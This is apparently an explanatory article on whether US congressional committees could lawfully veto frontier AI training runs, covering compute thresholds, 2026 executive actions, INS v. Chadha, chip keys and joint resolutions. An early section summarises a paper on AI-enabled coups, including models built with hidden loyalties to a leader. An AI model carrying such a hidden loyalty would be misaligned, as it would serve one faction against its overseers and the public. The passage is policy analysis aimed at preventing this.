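# Legislative committees and the power to block frontier AI training

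## What it would mean for a committee to control AI training

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. Thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training data well. The developer then refines and tests the model, and either releases it or keeps it for its own use. Only a few companies can pay for this. In the United States they include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and each starts a run when its own management decides to. The US government has recently become involved in when finished models are released to the public. Whether a legislature, or one of its committees, could hold or share the power to stop the training itself depends on the kind of power the committee has and on whether there is any official decision for it to act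 on.

A law that applies only to frontier runs has to pick them out before the model exists, when nobody can yet test its abilities. Lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold for this, meaning an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. A common figure is 10^26 operations. The total for a run is a simple product:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time

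A developer with 25,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, reaches 10^26 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. This method appeals to regulators because anyone who knows the chips and the schedule can calculate the total in advance.

The consequence of crossing a threshold depends on the law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with a very large amount of computing power to notify the federal government before training and to share their safety tests, according to the law firm Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Developers did not have to ask permission, and President Trump rescinded the order at the start of his term. As methods improve, developers can also achieve the same ability with less computation, so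 the models that a law's drafters meant to cover gradually fall below a threshold fixed in statute.

### Why bring in a legislature

The argument for a legislative check starts from the fear that one person or a small group could control the most powerful AI systems alone. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wanted to seize a state has until now needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Capable AI systems could do their work instead.

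The paper describes three ways this could happen. A leader could fill the armed forces and the administration with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader personally. Someone inside a developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which would remain as government and industry adopted it. Or a few people could reserve for themselves systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. The paper treats both company executives and heads of government as possible culprits, so moving control of AI from one group to the other does not remove the danger. Its proposed remedies include rules on what AI systems may do for the people who command them, audits for hidden loyalties, and oversight by several independent parties.

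A legislature is an obvious candidate for one of those parties. It has its own legal authority, its members come from rival parties, and neither a company nor a president can dismiss them. If a training run needed a committee's agreement, a would-be ruler would have to win over one more group of people. Still, a veto over training goes further than the oversight the paper calls for, and it needs a separate justification.

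Giving another body power over AI training can make the problem worse. A committee that judges training runs one by one can refuse several developers and approve another, giving that developer the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. This could happen without anyone planning it, if a majority loyal to the president approved companies friendly to the administration or a chair traded consent for favours. A refusal also binds only developers within reach of the country's law, so rivals abroad can keep training.

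The strength of this objection depends on the rules of the veto. A committee that can only block training cannot build a system itself. It has little room to favor one developer if it must apply the same published standard to all of them, and even less if some members of the minority party must agree. Without such safeguards the objection is strong, because the legislative check could amount to a second approval from the president's own party.

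### Four degrees of authority

In the weakest form of control, a committee has a right to be told that a company or agency plans a training run, how large it will be and what tests the developer has done. Members can respond with questions, hearings or a bill. Biden's 2023 executive order created a duty of this kind, though the notices went to the executive branch, not Congress.

A committee with the power to delay can hold up a training run, or the government decision that permits it, for a fixed number of days or for as long as the committee's leaders object. Waiting is expensive for a developer whose chips sit idle while competitors carry on, so members may be able to extract changes without holding a vote.

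A power to block lets the committee or the chamber stop a training run outright. The law can require the members' consent before a run starts, or it can give them only a right to cancel it. If they do nothing, the run can't go ahead under the first form but can under the second. Because legislative bodies are often slow and divided, the choice of form may decide more cases than their votes do.

Control of public spending gives Congress power over whatever the state pays for. Congress can decline to fund a government supercomputer, or forbid an agency to spend anything on issuing licences. Its control of spending gives it much less power over a company that trains AI with its investors' money. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the firms whose executives met Trump at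 the White House in September 2026 are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure.

### Government decisions and private runs

How this works depends on who is doing the training. When an agency licenses a training run, or a department starts its own in a national laboratory, the government has made an official decision, with a date and a responsible officer. A statute can let a committee check that decision, for instance by making the licence take effect only some weeks after the committee has received notice.

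If a company trains a model in its own data centre with its own money, there is no official act for a committee to veto, because a US company needs no permission for what the law does not forbid. Before a committee, or Congress as a whole, could have a say over licences, Congress would have to pass a statute that forbids training runs above some threshold without one, and choose an agency to grant or refuse them. A proposal to "give Congress a veto over AI training" therefore combines a ban on unlicensed runs with a veto over licences, and the ban is the larger change.

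US policy has so far avoided that step. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to design a voluntary framework and gives Congress no role. Developers can let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count, based on a classified test of cyber capabilities with no compute threshold, so the test needs a model that already exists in some form. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of new models.

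### Who decides as of December 2026

Companies decide when to train, but the executive has had more influence over release in practice than the text of the June order would suggest. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 as a limited preview for about 20 partners that the US government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). It did so at the government's request, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*, but opposed making such previews a permanent requirement. The framework for evaluating advanced models was not yet in place, and the order gave agencies until 1 August to design it.

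The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI for the Commerce Department, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the center's questions. On 8 July, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that the department had cleared the model for wide release. The government had individually approved each preview partner, which Stan describes as a first for an American frontier model.

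The episode is a precedent for the executive delaying a model's release without a statutory power to refuse it, but not for stopping a training run, because OpenAI had already trained the model. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted on the day of the signing that the framework relied on incentives and did not make public release conditional on government approval. A developer that wants good relations with the government may comply with a request anyway. This makes it harder to add a legislative check, since a request leaves no licence or order for members of Congress to cancel. The delay also gave the executive alone a say over who could use a leading model early. The preview was short and some 20 organisations shared the access, so it was far from the coup scenarios, but a longer preview for fewer organisations would come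 closer to them.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House meeting, but Rugaber and colleagues list only Trump and company executives as signatories. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

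On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. These reports list no senator or representative among the members. The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility. As of 5 October, Trump had not said what powers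 it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

No federal law gives Congress or any of its committees a vote on a training run. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service found that no federal legislation establishing broad regulatory authority over AI development or use had passed (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The main federal steps on frontier models since then have been an executive order, a voluntary accord and a task force. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded to the June 2026 order by asking Congress to make its protections mandatory (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Six months later, there were still only proposals for what such a law should contain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*,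 reports a new essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out a five-part plan for AI legislation. Several AI bills are pending.

Congress could stop a class of training runs at any time by passing an ordinary law, which a committee cannot do by itself. Passing a law takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

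### How a congressional committee works

The House and the Senate each divide their work among committees. Each committee has a jurisdiction, which is the set of subjects and agencies it legislates on and oversees. The party with a majority in the chamber normally has a majority on the committee and supplies its chair, who decides which bills and hearings the committee takes up. The senior member of the other party is the ranking member (on the Senate Intelligence Committee, the vice chair). Both parties employ staff, who draft texts, question agencies and prepare the members. Their work matters a great deal when the subject is technical.

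Committees decide by majority vote. A bill that a committee approves goes to the full chamber and has no legal force yet. A committee's main direct power over outsiders is the subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. The rules for issuing subpoenas vary. According to the May 2026 version of a staffer's guide from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, the chair of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee can issue them without the ranking member's consent. Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was seeking the same power. A chair with that power could force a developer to disclose its training plans but could not make it delay training.

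The guide lists 15 committees with a role in AI, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. It leaves out the two Appropriations Committees, which write spending bills, so 17 is a fairer count. The table arranges the 15 by the matters most relevant to a training run or a model's release, using the jurisdictions the Future of Life Institute gives.

| Matter | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
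| Technical standards and model testing (National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST) | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Consumer protection (FTC) | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Energy and Commerce |
| Export controls (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Foreign Affairs |
| Civilian cybersecurity (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
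| Intelligence agencies, including the NSA | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Military uses and research | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Energy Department research | Energy and Natural Resources | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Justice Department and law enforcement | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Treaties and foreign policy | Foreign Relations | Foreign Affairs |

Congress divides oversight among committees by agency, and frontier AI involves many agencies. The June order alone gives the NSA, CISA, NIST and the Department of War (the Pentagon) roles in designating covered models or designing the framework. Four committees in each chamber could therefore claim to oversee the review of a single model. Jurisdiction also differs between the chambers. Export controls on chips fall under the Banking Committee in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House, so a notice about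 the same chips goes to two groups of members who otherwise deal with different subjects.

A statute that gave a congressional committee power over training runs would have to name the committee, and the committees it passed over would have reason to resist. Congress also could not directly give any committee a binding veto, because the Supreme Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.

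## Why a US committee cannot hold a binding veto

A legislative veto is a statutory power that lets one or both chambers of Congress, or a committee, cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. In a committee veto, a committee can cancel the decision, or an agency can act only with the committee's approval. A committee's power to stop a frontier training run would be a veto of this kind. Congress used legislative vetoes for half a century before the Supreme Court ruled against them, leaving a long record of how they worked.

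### Half a century of legislative vetoes

In 1929 President Hoover wanted authority to reorganise the executive branch. To reassure Congress, he proposed to act only with a joint committee's approval, or to give Congress a limited time to revise his plans. Congress granted the authority in 1932, subject to legislative review. Justice Byron White told this history in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983). By his count, presidents had since sent Congress 115 reorganisation plans, and Congress had vetoed 23.

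During the Second World War, Congress passed more than 30 statutes that gave the president new powers subject to a legislative veto. In the 1970s it used vetoes to settle disputes with presidents over war powers, arms sales, nuclear exports and money that presidents declined to spend. By 1975, 196 statutes contained 295 veto procedures, and Congress had passed 89 of those statutes since 1970.

For about 25 years after World War II, presidents generally accepted vetoes by a whole chamber in exchange for wider authority, but they kept objecting to committee vetoes. A Senate subcommittee noted the same pattern in 1969. Committee vetoes were therefore already the most disputed kind before the Supreme Court ruled on any legislative veto.

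Congress tried several other arrangements for immigration before it settled on a one-chamber veto. Under a 1924 law, a deportable immigrant could stay lawfully only if Congress passed a private bill, a law for that one person. Representative Dies complained in 1937 that the House had spent five and a half hours on four such bills without disposing of any. In 1940 Congress let the attorney general suspend deportations unless both chambers disapproved. In 1948 it required both chambers to approve each suspension. A year later the House Judiciary Committee reported that voting on many thousands of cases a year was "not workable", and in 1952 Congress allowed either chamber to veto a suspension. A committee voting on frontier training runs would have far fewer cases, so workload is not the main obstacle here.

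### The deportation of Jagdish Chadha

Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States in 1966 on a student visa. The visa expired in 1972, and the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) began deportation proceedings the next year. Chadha admitted that he had overstayed and applied for a suspension of deportation, which the attorney general could grant to a person of good moral character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. In June 1974 an immigration judge found that Chadha met these conditions and suspended his deportation, and the government reported the decision to Congress.

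Congress did nothing for almost 18 months. On 12 December 1975, a week before the deadline, Representative Joshua Eilberg, who chaired the House subcommittee on immigration, introduced a resolution opposing permanent residence for six people, including Chadha. He told the House that the committee had reviewed 340 cases and felt that these six did not meet the statutory requirements, particularly on hardship. The House passed the resolution on 16 December without a debate or a recorded vote. Nobody had printed the text or given it to the other members. A year earlier, Eilberg had assured a colleague that a similar resolution only confirmed what the attorney general intended, but it overruled him.

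The House formally voted, but a few committee members in effect made the decision. The case therefore gives a fair idea of how a committee veto might work when other members have little time for the subject.

The immigration judge and the appeal board both held that they had no power to question a statute, so Chadha faced deportation. He went to court, where the INS agreed that the veto was unconstitutional, leaving the House and Senate to defend it. A federal appeals court ruled for Chadha in 1980, and the Supreme Court affirmed by seven votes to two on 23 June 1983, seven and a half years after the House resolution.

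### The majority's reasoning

Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion for six of the justices starts from two requirements in Article I of the Constitution. Both chambers must pass a bill (bicameralism), and Congress must then send it to the president to sign or veto (presentment). The drafters of 1787 extended presentment to orders, resolutions and votes because James Madison feared that Congress would otherwise avoid the president's veto by calling a law something else.

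Not everything a chamber does is lawmaking, so the majority asked whether the House's resolution had the purpose and effect of changing the legal rights and duties of people outside the legislative branch. It did, because Chadha had been on course to become a permanent resident before the vote, and afterward the attorney general had to deport him. Without the veto clause, Congress could have done this only by passing a law, if at all. The majority concluded that the House had exercised legislative power without the Senate or the president.

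Congress had also decided, by statute, to leave these cases to the attorney general. It had to accept his decisions until it changed the statute, which again requires both chambers and presentment. Burger then listed four powers that the Constitution explicitly lets one chamber exercise alone with binding force. The House can impeach, and the Senate can try impeachments, approve appointments and approve treaties. None of these powers covers a veto over an official's decision. The majority was willing to assume that the legislative veto was useful, but held that this did not make it constitutional.

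The attorney general's decisions change people's rights too, and they never go through Congress. Burger answered that an official applying a statute must stay within its limits, which courts can enforce. White replied that no court had ever reviewed a decision to let someone stay in the country, since nobody had a reason to appeal. He was right about deportation, but the point is weaker for AI licences, because a developer that failed to get one would have reason to sue.

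### Powell's narrower ground and White's dissent

Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win but thought the majority had gone too far. In his view, the House had acted as a court by deciding that six particular people did not meet existing criteria, without a hearing, a right to a lawyer or any fixed rules of its own. Powell would have struck down this veto for that reason and left open whether Congress could veto general regulations or military action. A committee that ruled on one company's training run would also be judging a particular party, so its veto would probably also fail on Powell's ground.

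White wrote that the ruling sounded the "death knell" for nearly 200 other statutory provisions. Without the veto, he argued, Congress would have to either try to write laws detailed enough for every future case or hand over broad powers and lose control of them. The veto had let presidents obtain the authority they needed while Congress kept a say in its use.

White's legal argument was that the president, the House and the Senate have to agree only when the law's treatment of someone changes. Chadha was deportable to begin with. The attorney general proposed to change that, and an objection from either chamber left him deportable, just as if a private bill had failed. White also pointed to earlier cases in which the Court had let farmers vote on whether marketing restrictions would take effect, so Congress could apparently give private citizens a veto that it could not keep for itself.

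Even White's argument does not extend to a committee veto. He set such vetoes aside in a footnote, and his reasoning depends on both chambers having had the chance to object. If one committee can approve a training run on its own, most members of Congress have no part in the decision.

### Independent agencies and an airport board

Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court applied the ruling to regulations without hearing argument. One case concerned a natural gas law that let either chamber block a pricing rule from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The other concerned a law that let both chambers together block consumer protection rules from the Federal Trade Commission. The federal appeals court in Washington had unanimously struck down both vetoes, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported, and the Supreme Court affirmed. Writing alone in *Process Gas Consumers Group v.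 Consumer Energy Council* (1983), White protested that presidents have little control over independent agencies anyway, so a veto over their rules took nothing from the president. Theodore Olson, a Justice Department official who had helped prepare the government's case, wrote that the Court had "conclusively rejected" the legislative veto.

Congress also cannot give such a power to someone it controls. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a law that let the Comptroller General, whom Congress could remove, revise the federal budget. The Court held that because Congress may not execute the laws itself, it cannot give that job to an officer it controls.

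The closest precedent for a committee that rules on training runs is the review board for Washington's National and Dulles airports. In 1986 Congress agreed to lease the airports to a regional authority, on condition that the authority set up a board of nine members of Congress. Eight of them had to sit on committees that dealt with transport. The board could veto the authority's budget, bonds, regulations, master plan and choice of chief executive. On paper, its members served "in their individual capacities" as representatives of airport users.

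Residents under the flight paths sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). The majority treated the board as an agent of Congress, because Congress had demanded its creation, defined its powers and controlled its membership. The majority did not need to decide whether the board's power was executive or legislative, because agents of Congress cannot exercise executive power and Congress must use legislative power by passing a law. The board had never vetoed the plan that the residents opposed, but they could still sue because the threat of a veto would have influenced the authority's directors as they drew up the plan.

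Congress tried again within six months. The new board had no veto, and its members no longer had to come from Congress, but the authority still had to choose them from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* on the bill objected that giving significant federal authority to people chosen this way would breach the Constitution's rules on appointments. Eight of the nine people chosen were members of Congress from committees responsible for air transport.

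If the authority rejected the new board's advice, its decision had to wait 60 legislative days while Congress considered blocking it. The D.C. Circuit struck down this version too, in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994). The judges explained that Congress may make every decision of a certain type wait for the same period, but this board could choose which decisions would wait, which gave it leverage over the authority. A committee that could pick which training runs to delay would have the same problem.

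### Criticism of the ruling

Scholars had argued about the legislative veto long before 1983, and White's dissent in *Chadha* lists a dozen works on each side. Antonin Scalia, one of the opponents, called the veto a "false remedy" in a 1979 article and later, as a justice, voted against the airport board.

One historical criticism is that the first Congress, which included many of the people who had drafted the Constitution, re-enacted a law in 1789 that let Congress disapprove laws made in the Northwest Territory. The House later passed resolutions against territorial laws at least twice, and White found no sign that anyone expected them to go to the president. He conceded that this did not settle the question. The Senate never agreed to those resolutions, and they involved whole chambers, so they are weak support for a committee veto.

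Critics also object that the Court struck down the veto but left the attorney general's power in place, even though Congress had granted that power on the understanding that it could overrule him. The majority relied on a clause in the immigration law that preserved the rest if any part proved invalid, and reasoned that Congress would not have wanted to go back to private bills. White answered that Congress had insisted on a say in these cases for 40 years and had repeatedly refused to give the executive final authority. His reading of the history is stronger, though the plain wording of the clause supported the majority.

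Javits and Klein, whose 1977 article White quotes, warned that a law passed after the executive has acted can come too late. Their examples included an arms sale that Congress cancels after the fact, damaging relations with the buyer. Similarly, Congress can restrict a finished AI model or order its deletion, but copies may already exist. Defenders of the ruling can reply that Congress can still require notice and a delay before the executive acts, which leaves time to pass a law.

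Evidence on how well the veto worked is mixed. In *Congressional Control of Administrative Regulation*, Bruff and Gellhorn (1977) examined five federal programmes whose rules Congress could veto, and concluded that extending the veto to all agency rules was unlikely to make government more efficient and might get in the way of reasoned decisions. Chadha's treatment supports their conclusion. But White reported that Congress had used its veto to overturn 65 presidential decisions to postpone spending, with no protest from the executive. The veto gave Congress real control over large questions such as spending, but Congress took little care over individual cases. Decisions on training runs would be individual cases about a large question, so it is unclear from this record how well a veto over them would work.

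### A clause for frontier training runs

Suppose a bill said that no run above 10^26 operations may begin without the approval of committee X. The committee's approval would make an otherwise illegal run legal, so it would change the rights of a company outside Congress, which is the majority's test in *Chadha*. None of the four exceptions in the Constitution applies.

Under the airport decision, the bill's drafter could not save the veto by arguing that a refusal changes nothing because the ban itself comes from a law that both chambers passed and the president signed. This version of White's argument fits this clause better than it fitted Chadha's case, but a committee that applies the law to particular runs is still executing it, which members of Congress may not do. If the committee is instead setting policy on which runs to allow, it is legislating without the rest of Congress and the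 president.

Redrafting the veto does not help much. Letting the committee cancel licences issued by an agency would repeat the arrangement in *Chadha*, with a smaller body casting the vote. *Process Gas* rules out a legislative veto over an independent commission's rules, even one that requires both chambers to agree. Calling the members private citizens, or letting congressional leaders nominate outsiders, repeats what Congress tried with the Washington airports. Agencies still informally seek the approval of some committees, but that does not legally bind a developer. Congress could lawfully give the decision to a commission whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The committee could then question the commission but not overrule it.

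A court that strikes down the committee's role must also decide whether the rest of the law survives. It asks whether Congress would have passed the remainder on its own, and whether the remainder can work as a law. If the law has a severability clause, a provision that the rest should survive, the court presumes that it does. The table gives the likely results for three versions of the bill.

| Version of the bill | Likely result without the committee's veto |
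|---|---|
| The sentence above, with nothing else | The whole sentence falls and companies may train freely |
| A department licenses runs, committee X may cancel a licence, and the bill has a severability clause | The department decides alone |
| The same, but licensing stops if a court removes the veto | No new licences until Congress changes the law |

In the first version, a court could instead delete only the words about the committee, which would leave a total ban on runs above the threshold. Congress is very unlikely to have passed that ban without those words, so the court would probably strike the whole sentence.

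The second version has the worst outcome for anyone who wants a check on the president, because Congress would have given the executive branch a new power over AI training and then lost the veto it received in return.

The third version copies a clause in the airport law that removed the authority's power to make major decisions if a court disabled the board. That clause helped the residents to sue, because winning would stop the plan they opposed. A developer that had been refused a training run might struggle to show that winning would help it, since nobody could then license the run. The clause could therefore protect an unconstitutional veto from the companies most likely to challenge it, although rivals or other opponents of an approved run might still sue.

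### A committee that holds a key

A committee could also control training through the chips. A cryptographic key is a long secret number that lets its holder produce digital signatures nobody else can forge. A manufacturer could build chips that run a very large job only after they receive a valid signature for it. If a committee held the key, a developer would send it the details of a planned run, the committee would vote, and its staff would sign the request only if the vote passed.

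No court has ruled on an arrangement like this, but the existing cases weigh clearly against it. In the airport case, the Court considered what the board could do in practice and gave no weight to how its members were labeled. It also cited *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928), in which a committee of two legislators and one executive official voted the Philippine government's shares in companies it owned. The legislators only controlled an asset and gave no orders to the public, but the Court still held that they were doing executive work. Members of Congress who controlled access to chips would be doing much the same.

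Engineers can split a key so that, for example, a federal agency and a committee must both take part before a signature is valid, but this would not solve the problem because the committee's share would work as a veto. Government ownership of the chips would not help either, since the airports were federal property and the Supreme Court rejected a defence based on that fact. It is less clear whether this reasoning applies if a company voluntarily gives members of Congress a share of its key, with no law or federal condition behind the arrangement. But the company could then presumably build its next data centre without the lock.

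If a committee refuses written permission under an invalid statute, a developer can start the run anyway and argue in court that the refusal had no legal force. That option disappears if the committee holds a key to the chips, because they stay locked until someone signs the request or changes the hardware. Chadha's case lasted more than seven years from the House vote to the final judgment, and a much shorter dispute could outlast the commercial value of a training run. Even a court order against the committee might leave the chips unusable if the law named nobody else to hold the key. Congress would need to name an executive official as a substitute, which again leaves the executive in sole control.

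### An Act against one company

Both chambers could pass, and the president could sign, a bill that forbids a named company to carry out a planned training run. That would meet the majority's objection in *Chadha*. Powell's objection would still apply in part, because Congress would be judging one party without a hearing. However, he was criticizing a chamber that acted without any outside check, and the president's signature would provide one.

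Article I also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. Powell cited this ban as evidence that the framers did not want legislatures to act as courts. The majority in *Chadha* left open whether Congress could order one person's deportation by an ordinary law, but it quoted Attorney General Robert Jackson, who objected to such a bill in 1940 because no Act of Congress had ever singled out a named individual for deportation.

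A law that singles someone out is a bill of attainder only if it punishes them. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that put former president Richard Nixon's papers in government custody, because its purpose was to preserve them. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld, as a security measure, a law that named the Russian software company Kaspersky Lab and barred federal agencies from using its products. But barring people from an activity can count as punishment. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), which Powell quotes, the Court struck down a law that barred Communist Party members from union office.

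An Act that pauses one training run until the developer passes specified safety tests would look preventive, especially if Congress had evidence of a danger particular to that run. A permanent ban on a company whose executives had angered the majority party would look much more like punishment. The outcome is uncertain in cases between these two, and a court would probably ask why Congress had not restricted similar runs by other companies.

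Congress can reduce the risk by writing a general rule, such as a compute threshold. But there are so few frontier developers that a threshold can identify a company almost as precisely as its name. If only one developer plans a run above 10^28 operations, a ban on runs that large applies, for now, only to that developer. Judges may look past neutral wording, as the D.C. Circuit did when it found that few people outside the relevant committees could meet the new requirements for the airport board. A threshold that several developers expect to reach soon would be easier to defend.

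## Waiting periods and joint resolutions, from arms sales to AI chips

Congress cannot give a committee a veto, but it can make the executive wait while Congress considers passing a law. A statute can require an agency to notify Congress, usually through named committees, before making a certain type of decision, and then to wait a set period before acting. During that period, both chambers can pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which goes to the president to sign or veto, like any other bill. Most of these statutes also set fast-track rules, which limit debate and make it harder for congressional leaders to avoid a vote.

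The majority in *Chadha* did not object to this method. In a footnote, it contrasted the House's veto with the procedural rules that the Supreme Court writes for federal courts, which take effect only after Congress has had time to study them. When the Court sent over new rules of evidence in early 1973, Congress used the delay to pass a law, signed by President Nixon, that suspended the rules until Congress approved them. It later enacted its own version. A waiting period can therefore allow Congress to block a proposal if the president is willing to sign the law that blocks it.

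### Arms sales under section 36

Congress has used waiting periods and joint resolutions longest for arms sales. Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the executive to formally notify Congress 30 days before approving a large arms sale by the US government or a large arms export by a US company. The period is 15 days if the buyer is a NATO member or another close ally (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). These are calendar days, so weekends and recesses count.

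The original Act let Congress block a sale by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. *Chadha* made that unenforceable, and in early 1986 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution.

The new rule had its first serious test that spring, when President Reagan proposed to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62. Under the old procedure, those votes would have blocked it. Reagan vetoed the resolution, and on 5 June the Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override him fell one short of the required two thirds. The sale went ahead without the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, which Reagan had removed from the package to win votes.

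Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the Act, by Khawam's count, and none has blocked a sale. That record is a fair measure of Congress's formal power, but it understates Congress's influence, because officials negotiate with committee leaders before they send the formal notice.

The fast-track rules also differ between the chambers. If the Senate Foreign Relations Committee has not reported a resolution within ten days, a senator who supports it can move to remove it from the committee. In the House, a resolution gets priority only after the Foreign Affairs Committee has reported it. A House chair who favours a sale can usually prevent a vote by doing nothing, so the procedure gives that committee more power to protect a sale than to stop one.

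### The emergency waiver and the 2019 Saudi sales

The president can skip the waiting period by certifying that an emergency requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security. The certification must include a detailed justification, but the Act does not define "emergency".

On 24 May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used the waiver for 22 arms transfers worth about $8.1 billion to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, citing threats from Iran. Many members of Congress opposed arming Saudi Arabia because of its war in Yemen and the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The Senate passed 22 resolutions of disapproval on 20 June, two of them by 53 to 45 and the other 20 together by 51 to 45. The House passed three of the 22 in July. President Trump vetoed all three, and on 29 July the Senate failed to override the vetoes by votes of 45 to 40, 45 to 39 and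 46 to 41.

Each time, more senators had voted against the sales than for them. The State Department's inspector general concluded in 2020 that Pompeo had met the Act's requirements for an emergency. Members of both parties threatened to abolish the waiver. Khawam counts this threat among the reasons administrations usually prefer to consult Congress early.

A similar emergency waiver in a law on AI training would be easy to use, since a president could cite a foreign rival's progress at almost any time. The law could define the emergency narrowly, or make a waiver lapse after a few weeks unless Congress confirms it. Training takes months, so there could still be time to stop a run after a waiver lapsed, whereas weapons are much harder to get back once delivered.

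### Counting the votes

A president will normally veto a resolution that overturns a decision of the president's own administration. If every member votes, the override needs:

House: 2/3 × 435 = 290 representatives

Senate: 2/3 × 100 = 66.7, so 67 senators

Thirty-four senators or 146 representatives can therefore save the action, even if every other member of Congress opposes it. Under the Constitution, only members who vote are counted, so absences lower these numbers. In the first override vote of 2019, 85 senators voted, so an override needed 57 votes, 12 more than the opponents had.

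Disapproval works much better when the president agrees with Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 applies a similar procedure to federal regulations, and Congress used it to cancel 16 of them in 2017 and 2018. Nearly all dated from the Obama administration, and Trump willingly signed the resolutions. A new president might also want to cancel a predecessor's licence for a training run, but few runs would be under way on inauguration day.

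Congress can shift the burden to an action's supporters by requiring a joint resolution of approval. The action is then forbidden until both chambers pass the resolution and the president signs it. The president usually wants the action and so will sign, but a majority of either chamber can block it by refusing to pass the resolution. The table assumes that every member votes and that the president favours the action.

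| | Joint resolution of disapproval | Joint resolution of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Result if Congress does nothing | The action goes ahead after the wait | The action stays forbidden |
| Votes that stop the action | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Votes that save the action | 146 representatives or 34 senators | Majorities in both chambers |

Limits on debate matter more under the approval rule. Without them, ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could block an approval by refusing to end debate. The 60-vote requirement matters less to opponents who already need 67 votes to override a veto, although they may never get a vote at all.

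### Approval as a substitute for the veto

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, discussed the approval device in a 1984 lecture, *The Legislative Veto After Chadha*. A statute could let an agency's decision take effect only if Congress confirmed it by law within, for example, 60 days. Special rules in each chamber would guarantee a quick vote and rule out amendments. Each chamber would regain much the same power it had under the one-chamber veto, and the arrangement would satisfy the Constitution because nothing would take effect without both chambers and the president.

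The drawback is that Congress has to vote on every decision, including those nobody opposes. Congress dropped such a rule for deportation cases because of the workload, but the workload would be much lighter for frontier training runs.

Republicans in Congress have tried to apply the idea to regulation through the REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny). Under the bill, a major rule, generally one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, would lapse unless Congress approved it within 70 working days. In an emergency, the president could put a rule into force for 90 days. The House passed versions in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but the Senate passed none.

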